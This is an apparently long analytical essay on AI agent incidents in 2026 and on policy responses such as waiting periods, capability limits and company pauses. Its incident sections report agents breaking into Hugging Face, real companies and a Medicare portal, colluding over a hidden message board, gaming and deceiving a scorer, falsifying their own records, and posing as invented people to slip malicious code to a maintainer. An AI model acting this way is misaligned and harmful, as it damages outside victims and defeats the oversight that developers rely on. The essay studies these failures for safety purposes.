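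Each layer would need a different group to make it the default. Permissions and logs could become standard largely through the companies that sell agent software and their large customers, who can refuse to buy a system without them. Readable reasoning depends on the few companies that train frontier models, and probably on all of them, since one company's cheaper, unreadable model puts pressure on the rest. Several experts told Kahn that this precedent worried them more than Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

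Some people inside OpenAI were already pushing for an industry-wide commitment. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of them, including Korbak and Balesni, who had co-written a 2025 paper calling readable reasoning fragile. The three believe the dismissals were connected to their push for a commitment. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that raising safety concerns played no part in the dismissals.

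A standard would also need a metric. OpenAI's tests of how well a model controls its reasoning text are an obvious candidate, since the company's last three models scored very differently on them. But a fixed limit would give developers a reason to train for a good score, and a model trained that way might still be hard to monitor in ordinary work.

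## What autonomous agents did in 2025 and 2026, and what was learned from them

The argument for early shaping assumes that agents' first serious mistakes will be small and that developers will learn from them. In 2025 the known misbehaviour was mostly minor, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on software tests. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations. The 2026 break-ins test the argument better, because we can ask whether anyone had predicted them, whether developers or governments changed anything afterwards, and whether people could have learned the same things without giving agents access to the outside world.

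### Seven hundred agents and a check that didn't exist

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test called ExploitGym on several models. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. In less than a week they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

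Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had read that the automated scorer would also check how they got it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got the text, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

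According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system, downloaded four private code repositories and reached limited internal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, told Hugging Face that day and announced it publicly the next.

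Researchers already knew that agents cheat when developers reward results, but they were much less prepared for agents to cooperate. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had been wrong about when she joined the investigation, including the scale of the attack and the agents' willingness to help each other to their own detriment. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. She was also surprised by how hard the agents tried to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained small tests of a method that made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but incident investigators rely on the same records.

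### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to learn this earlier. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, during training. By May 26 agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked the store offline, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling that failure didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, two weeks after the June alarm.

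The agents were also learning during this time. The model behind most of the attack was trained while agents had access to the first message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Training that rewards results can strengthen faults that nobody notices, which is a drawback of letting agents make mistakes early.

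Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it withdrew the model and its derivatives and paused some other training. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After an alarm of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

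Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the underlying fault is gone. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say they stand by their conclusions. METR had asked for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, required by law if necessary.

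Most of these lessons didn't require a live attack. The message board, and the agents' readiness to use it, first appeared inside OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could have observed both on a fully sealed network. But the attack proved that agents could get through a real company's defences. The victim also went public, which seems to have done more to change OpenAI's behaviour than anything its staff had seen in May and June.

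### Three organisations and 141,006 test runs

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, beginning in April, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with its contractor Irregular.

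The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and it continued anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. The model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
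- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic finds it encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the open connection, but a less fair one of a model that knows it is attacking a real company and continues.

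The least expected finding was that Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse as a result. Safety researchers often worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than usual. Mistakes like this also limit what anyone can learn from live access, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation doesn't show how it would treat targets it believed were real. A simulated internet would have produced much the same evidence as Mythos 5's run without harming anyone.

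Such failures can also be very rare. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including at least one, and the true chance is probably lower because four of the six came from the same exercise. Developers therefore need to search a very large number of records, which they can do without connecting any agent to the internet. The records of these incidents had existed since April.

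Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on July 27 but couldn't reach one of them. The other two hadn't noticed the breaches. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic temporarily halted training, strengthened security and made organisational changes. One company's disclosure had led another to find and report harm that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which is good evidence that companies can learn from incidents.

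### The British tests

*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, describes misconduct by agents between July 25 and 28, even though OpenAI had already made its announcement and Anthropic had already stopped its own tests. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

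In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its security alarm and has found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models misbehave, because the runs weren't independent and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

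AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and didn't anticipate that they would use it to target people. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Actors or simulated users could have revealed the deception just as well. Live access also showed how real people responded, but AISI learned this by exposing people who hadn't agreed to take part. The maintainer in effect provided the human step that the test lacked. AISI admits that several attempts failed only narrowly, because somebody was vigilant. A maintainer as inattentive as most of the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts might have accepted the code.

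AISI now plans to require a reason for granting internet access and to monitor tests as they run. It admits it accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### Eighty-three days to an email

The Australian case is closer to ordinary use because nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on June 19, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor.

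OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of old runs and had documented it by August 12, 54 days after it happened. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and used an address meant for security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI safety institute nine days after that email. OpenAI said it had wanted to establish the facts first. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

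| Case | When agents acted | When those responsible understood | When they told the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27, with one out of reach |
| AISI's tests | July 25–28 | July 28 | By August 4 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |

The agent behaved fairly predictably. When it met a refusal while pursuing its goal, it looked for a way around it. A company and a government then relayed the news surprisingly badly, a weakness they could have discovered by running a drill with an invented breach.

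Australia responded by setting up a taskforce that will consider whether anyone broke the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government is also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said that the company now monitors training in real time and had warned New South Wales about a more recent breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This warning came much faster than the earlier one, which took 83 days, but an agent had still broken into a government system.

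The effect on public opinion is harder to establish. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. But the survey took place in August, before Australians knew about the Medicare breach, so it can't show whether the breach affected their views.

### How far this applies to ordinary use

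None of the agents ran with the full protections that customers normally get.

| Case | Internet access | Protections missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Forbidden, but agents broke through | Filters against hacking, the usual instructions, automatic review of actions, monitoring of reasoning |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Open by mistake | Filters and monitoring against misuse; the models kept their safety training |
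| AISI's tests | Open on purpose | Filters against hacking; live monitoring designed for the test |
| Medicare portal | Used for research | The typical safeguards of public models |

Testers switch off the filters because they can't measure what a model could do if it refuses every hacking task. But the missing protections seem to matter a lot. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack its infrastructure and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also concluded that its reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies were assessing their own safeguards, and they did so after they knew what to look for.

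We can't estimate from these incidents how often a paying customer's agent will break into a system, because most customers don't set impossible hacking exercises. But a 100-fold reduction in the rate would leave the number of incidents unchanged if people ran 100 times as many agents.

These incidents are evidence about internal use, which rules for commercial products would miss. Developers run their strongest and least tested models internally, often with fewer protections. A company that refused to sell autonomous agents but still trained and tested them could have had all of these incidents.

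### Whether developers learned fast enough

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and there is a good case for this hopeful reading. The victims could recover. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records for more incidents, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the review that followed the attack. The attack also helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. These results support building agents while they are still too weak to cause a disaster.

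The opposing reading is that these incidents came out of routine training and testing, were never planned as lessons, and harmed outsiders who hadn't accepted the risk. OpenAI also released a stronger system, GPT-6 Astra, 45 days after connecting its agents to the attack and only eight days after publishing its technical report. Business Standard reported that in September another internal model got past its safeguards and reached the internet, which led to a further pause. The agents in these incidents weren't particularly weak either, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were among the strongest models of the summer.

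The hopeful reading is well supported on detection and reporting, because OpenAI went from finding breaches in old records to catching one within two days. There is much less evidence that anyone has fixed the agents' behaviour. Cheating on tests was common knowledge by 2025, while the problem was still small, but OpenAI's training still reinforced more elaborate versions of it, and a large failure followed.

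### When exposure teaches

Developers learn from early exposure to autonomous agents only if someone with the authority to stop the work understands a failure before the next system arrives. OpenAI had the information in late May, but it didn't reach anyone with that authority until July, after the company had trained a new model under the faulty conditions. Early mistakes are more useful under a rule that suspicious activity must pause until someone explains it, because a junior employee's uncertainty is then enough to stop a run.

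Without such a rule, exposure can have the opposite effect. AISI allowed open internet access with weaker models and kept allowing it as the models became stronger. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a forbidden message board and let the test continue. Experienced users of coding agents let them run without approvals more often than new users do. Each uneventful run gives people a reason to relax, even though it is weak evidence about the next model, so autonomy can become normal without anyone having shown that it is safe.

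Cotra writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, so the figure mainly shows how alarmed she was. Her narrower point, that these failures were easy to see, is stronger. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, made little effort to hide from people, and left a huge record. Later agents might hide better, and she doubts there will be another warning this clear. If she is right, studying agents now is more valuable than studying them later, which favours building them early over waiting.

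But it doesn't favour giving agents live access early. Almost everything people learned about the agents' conduct in these four cases could have come from sealed networks, simulated people and a careful search of existing records. Live access is justified when a specific question remains after that work, the people exposed have agreed, and someone who can stop the run is watching. None of the four cases met all three conditions.

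## Slowing the loop with waiting periods and pauses

A developer can build strong autonomous systems but limit how soon each one helps make the next, a middle course between refusing to build them and building them as fast as possible. On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed putting such a limit into American law, and OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people. Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some of their own work that year, which provides some evidence of what a voluntary pause holds back.

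### Sixty to ninety days

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on its chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to try it.

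A law has to draw a line somewhere between these extremes, and Amodei proposes a waiting period. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. AI would still help to build AI, but people would have time to study each new model before it influenced the next.

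Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for any model that advances the frontier, but researchers can use the new model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The wait restricts very few autonomous loops. Business Standard describes a loop in which Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits. The model proposed a circuit, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of its designs were at least ten times as efficient as published ones. Anthropic could run that loop on the first day after training, because the wait applies only to work on future AI models. This fits the wider position of Amodei, who opposes handing government to AI but welcomes more autonomy in areas such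 as drug discovery and software.

His proposed law would also set capability thresholds. The government could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security. The block could last until the developer made those improvements, whereas a waiting period ends on a fixed date unless the agency extends it.

### What a wait does to the cycle

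Suppose a developer needs G days of work to produce the next model once it may use the current one, and must first wait W days. If no research happens during the wait, each cycle takes G + W days, and

slowdown = W / (G + W)

generations per year = 365 / (G + W)

The table uses 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, and invented figures for the length of a generation.

| Work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
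|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 a year | 2.7 a year (10% slower) | 1.9 a year (38% slower) |
| 30 days | 12 a year | 8.3 a year (32% slower) | 3.5 a year (71% slower) |
| 1 day | 365 a year | 24 a year (93% slower) | 4.8 a year (99% slower) |

A waiting period slows research little while people do most of the work, but slows it more as the loop speeds up. However fast the work becomes, a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Legislators therefore don't have to predict when AI research will accelerate. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, which would barely limit a runaway loop.

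The rule limits the number of generations but not how much each one may improve on the last. A developer allowed only four a year has a reason to put more computing power and more new methods into each. Four large steps may be more dangerous than 12 small ones, because each new model would be less familiar after a large step.

### Research that continues during the wait

People don't stop working when the newest model is off limits. If research continues at a share a of its normal speed, and the next model isn't finished before the wait ends, the delay per generation is only

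(1 − a) × W

The evaluator METR has published a finding that gives a rough idea of a. According to the blog Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. METR thought around 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If the earlier speed was 1 and the current speed is 2, AI contributes 0.8. Without that contribution, the speed would be 1.2, or 60% of the current speed.

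At 60%, a 14-day wait slows a 120-day cycle by about 4% rather than 10%, and a 75-day wait slows it by 20% rather than 38%. These figures are rough because METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The true slowdown is probably smaller, because all but the newest model remain in use during a waiting period.

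Older models matter even more in a fast loop. Suppose a generation takes 30 days and the previous model works at 80% of the new one's speed. Under a 75-day wait, the previous model would finish the next generation in 37.5 days, halfway through the wait. The loop would at first slow by 20% instead of 71%. The slowdown would then grow, because researchers would have to rely on models several generations old. The limit of four to six generations a year would still hold for any chain in which each model helps build the next, but a company could produce more models than that.

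The safety exemption is a small loophole if everyone labels their work honestly. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* cites a blog post in which Anthropic said that 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research went to safety during a sample week in July. Even if all of that work secretly advanced capability, a 75-day wait would still have the effect of a 66-day one. But the boundary between safety and capability work is unclear. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists stronger reinforcement learning environments and better pretraining data among the safety measures. Both could also make a model more capable, so a company that wanted to evade the rule could probably label a lot of its research as safety work.

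The definition of a new model leaves more room for evasion. Amodei's legal wait would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer could avoid some waits by releasing a series of small upgrades. If only every third upgrade triggered a 75-day wait, the average delay would be 25 days per upgrade. With 30 days of work per upgrade, the loop would slow by 45%, compared with 71% if every upgrade triggered the wait. The law would also have to cover the copies that developers save during training. Otherwise researchers could start using a nearly finished model before the waiting period began.

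Lifland's team estimated the delay with a more detailed model of AI progress. They generously assumed that the law would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

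These medians are highly uncertain. In both rows, the total delay equals only one or two waiting periods, so either few model generations remain before those milestones or much of the research continues while the newest model waits. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but on these estimates his proposed wait would add less than half a year.

### A limit on the gap between AI and people

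In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is vastly beyond their understanding. They want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of several capability thresholds.

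Unlike a waiting period, which limits the speed of progress, this proposal limits the level that AI may reach, so it could stop progress entirely for as long as safeguards fell short. OpenAI had considered a speed limit much earlier. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading projects could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text:

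perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

If a model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Better predictors have lower perplexity. OpenAI has published its progress on this measure, despite the commercial sensitivity, so that other companies can compare theirs.

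Perplexity may be a poor measure of autonomy. Developers now get much of an agent's skill by training it to act, which can make it far more effective without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The other evaluations would have to detect that improvement.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI had already found that learning to predict text more accurately helps models reason without writing their reasoning down. Lower perplexity would therefore tend to make the monitoring requirement harder to meet. That seems sensible for a safety limit, but it also gives developers a strong reason to argue for a lenient test.

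Letting the limit rise with human capabilities creates another problem, because people can do more with a strong AI system than without one. If the standard counts people with their AI tools, every improvement in AI will help to raise the limit on AI. The limit stays firm only if the comparison is with unaided people, and Altman and Brockman don't specify which they mean. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea and admits that "the details will matter a lot". Tech Trenches objects that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

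### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Company | What it held back | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September; its essay doesn't say for how long | An internal model had gained unauthorised internet access |
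| OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 28 | Safety concerns among its researchers |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of the weights, and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced November 30, with no fixed end | Its classifiers need to detect misuse better |

In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports what triggered OpenAI's September pause, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the reason for the halted rollout. Anthropic CEO Amodei says that no incident prompted the pretraining delay and that he will extend it if the company hasn't made enough progress by January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

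Mathur reports that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, with more than 100 others to follow. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Before adopting a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method is safe and leaves models easy to monitor. This check could catch a design like Astra's recurrent depth before it became part of a product.

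Companies continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, said, "We called for pacing, not pausing." On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and, for vetted organisations only, Mythos 5.2.

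Research also continued while pretraining waited, and the postponed run can use any better methods found in the meantime. Lifland's model implies that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. On these numbers, faster progress later would cancel about 93% to 95% of the delay. A six-week pause in one activity may therefore gain less time than a 14-day wait that applies to every new model.

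Holding back a release does even less to slow the research loop. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with internal debates at both companies, who said in November that each had unreleased models far more capable than anything it sold. If employees are allowed to use those models for research, the loop can keep running while customers and outside researchers see only older systems. Under a waiting period, by contrast, customers may get a new model before the company's own capability researchers do.

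Both companies say that restraint set them back, though neither has put a price on it. Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei refers to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He wrote in October that withholding Mythos had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. Their rivals kept releasing models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it scored within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Google says that the Gemini 4 model it released on November 18 ranks first on an index of coding agents.

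The six-week delay didn't alarm investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. A long halt to releases would be more serious, because more than 80% of the company's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A waiting period costs the company less because it can sell the new model in the meantime.

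### Whether outsiders can tell

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, they won't see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. A critic on X accused the company of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint.

Anthropic's stock-market filing partly answers this objection. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in the October 26 filing that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Because the disclosure came before November, it counts against the idea that Anthropic simply renamed a missed deadline afterwards, though the company may have known in October that it would be late. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus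 carries legal risk. Accounts of the filing say the delay was meant to protect the weights from theft, while Amodei's essay also cites alignment.

Some conclusions critics draw from the filing are too strong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but leave the rest of pacing to the industry as a whole. But the delay disclosed in the filing was already a unilateral step, and the 14-day wait a month later was another, though both are small.

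Two other parts of the filing seem to conflict. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop by having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing also warns that models could pass on flaws to their successors in ways that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them. A company in that position has a reason to want a waiting period that also binds its competitors.

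The 14-day wait is harder to verify than the delay in pretraining. Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't mention anyone who checks the wait or a published log of which jobs used the new model. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* raises the same doubt about any speed limit on self-improvement, since outsiders can't see what a data centre is computing.

However, someone inside the company could check a waiting period fairly easily. An inspector would need the date when training ended, a record of every job that used the model, and a judgement about whether each job counted as safety work. The inspector can get the first two from computer logs, given access to all the company's machines. Amodei suggests relying on an evaluator for the judgement. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so it could ask METR to check the 14-day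 waiting period and publish the result.

Anthropic has endorsed this standard itself, saying in June that a pause would need a credible way to show that the leading laboratories had slowed down, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied that he didn't think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Moving the start of a major training run is some evidence against his view, but until an outsider checks the 14-day wait, the only evidence for it is Anthropic's own statement.

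### Too short, or too easy to satisfy

Lifland welcomes waiting periods, including the 14-day experiment, which he thinks is useful practice. He mainly objects that 60 to 90 days is too short. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than set thresholds that block models without adequate safeguards. The science of assessing risk is immature, so decisions to block a model will involve contested judgements. Lifland would still let the government make them, because otherwise companies would weigh the public risks of their own work. A cap on research computing would avoid some of the problems with waiting periods, since it applies every day and doesn't depend on which model counts as new.

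A longer wait would use up more of the American lead over China, unless China adopted one too. By Lifland's estimates, the proposed wait would delay the later milestone by 29% to 83% of a 6-to-12-month lead. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China in other ways, particularly with chip controls, and has room to take reasonable precautions. thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes.

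thezvi is more worried that companies could comply with the law without becoming safer. Risk assessments work when a company honours the spirit of the exercise, but Meta or xAI could probably satisfy the wording with an uninformative report. Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's AI safety law and another that thezvi considers the real one. The major laboratories also test their models before release anyway, so compulsory tests would add little unless a bad result had consequences. Amodei's answer is that regulators could block models, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules.

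Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than the essay. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress and that became public in October. The bill would have let a court stop a model only if the Commerce Department requested it and there was an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the first press report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

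thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, his disagreement with Lifland is mostly about whether China would ever agree. If he wouldn't, it depends on how valuable AI's benefits are and on his belief that people can build AI safely, for which thezvi finds no argument in the essay.
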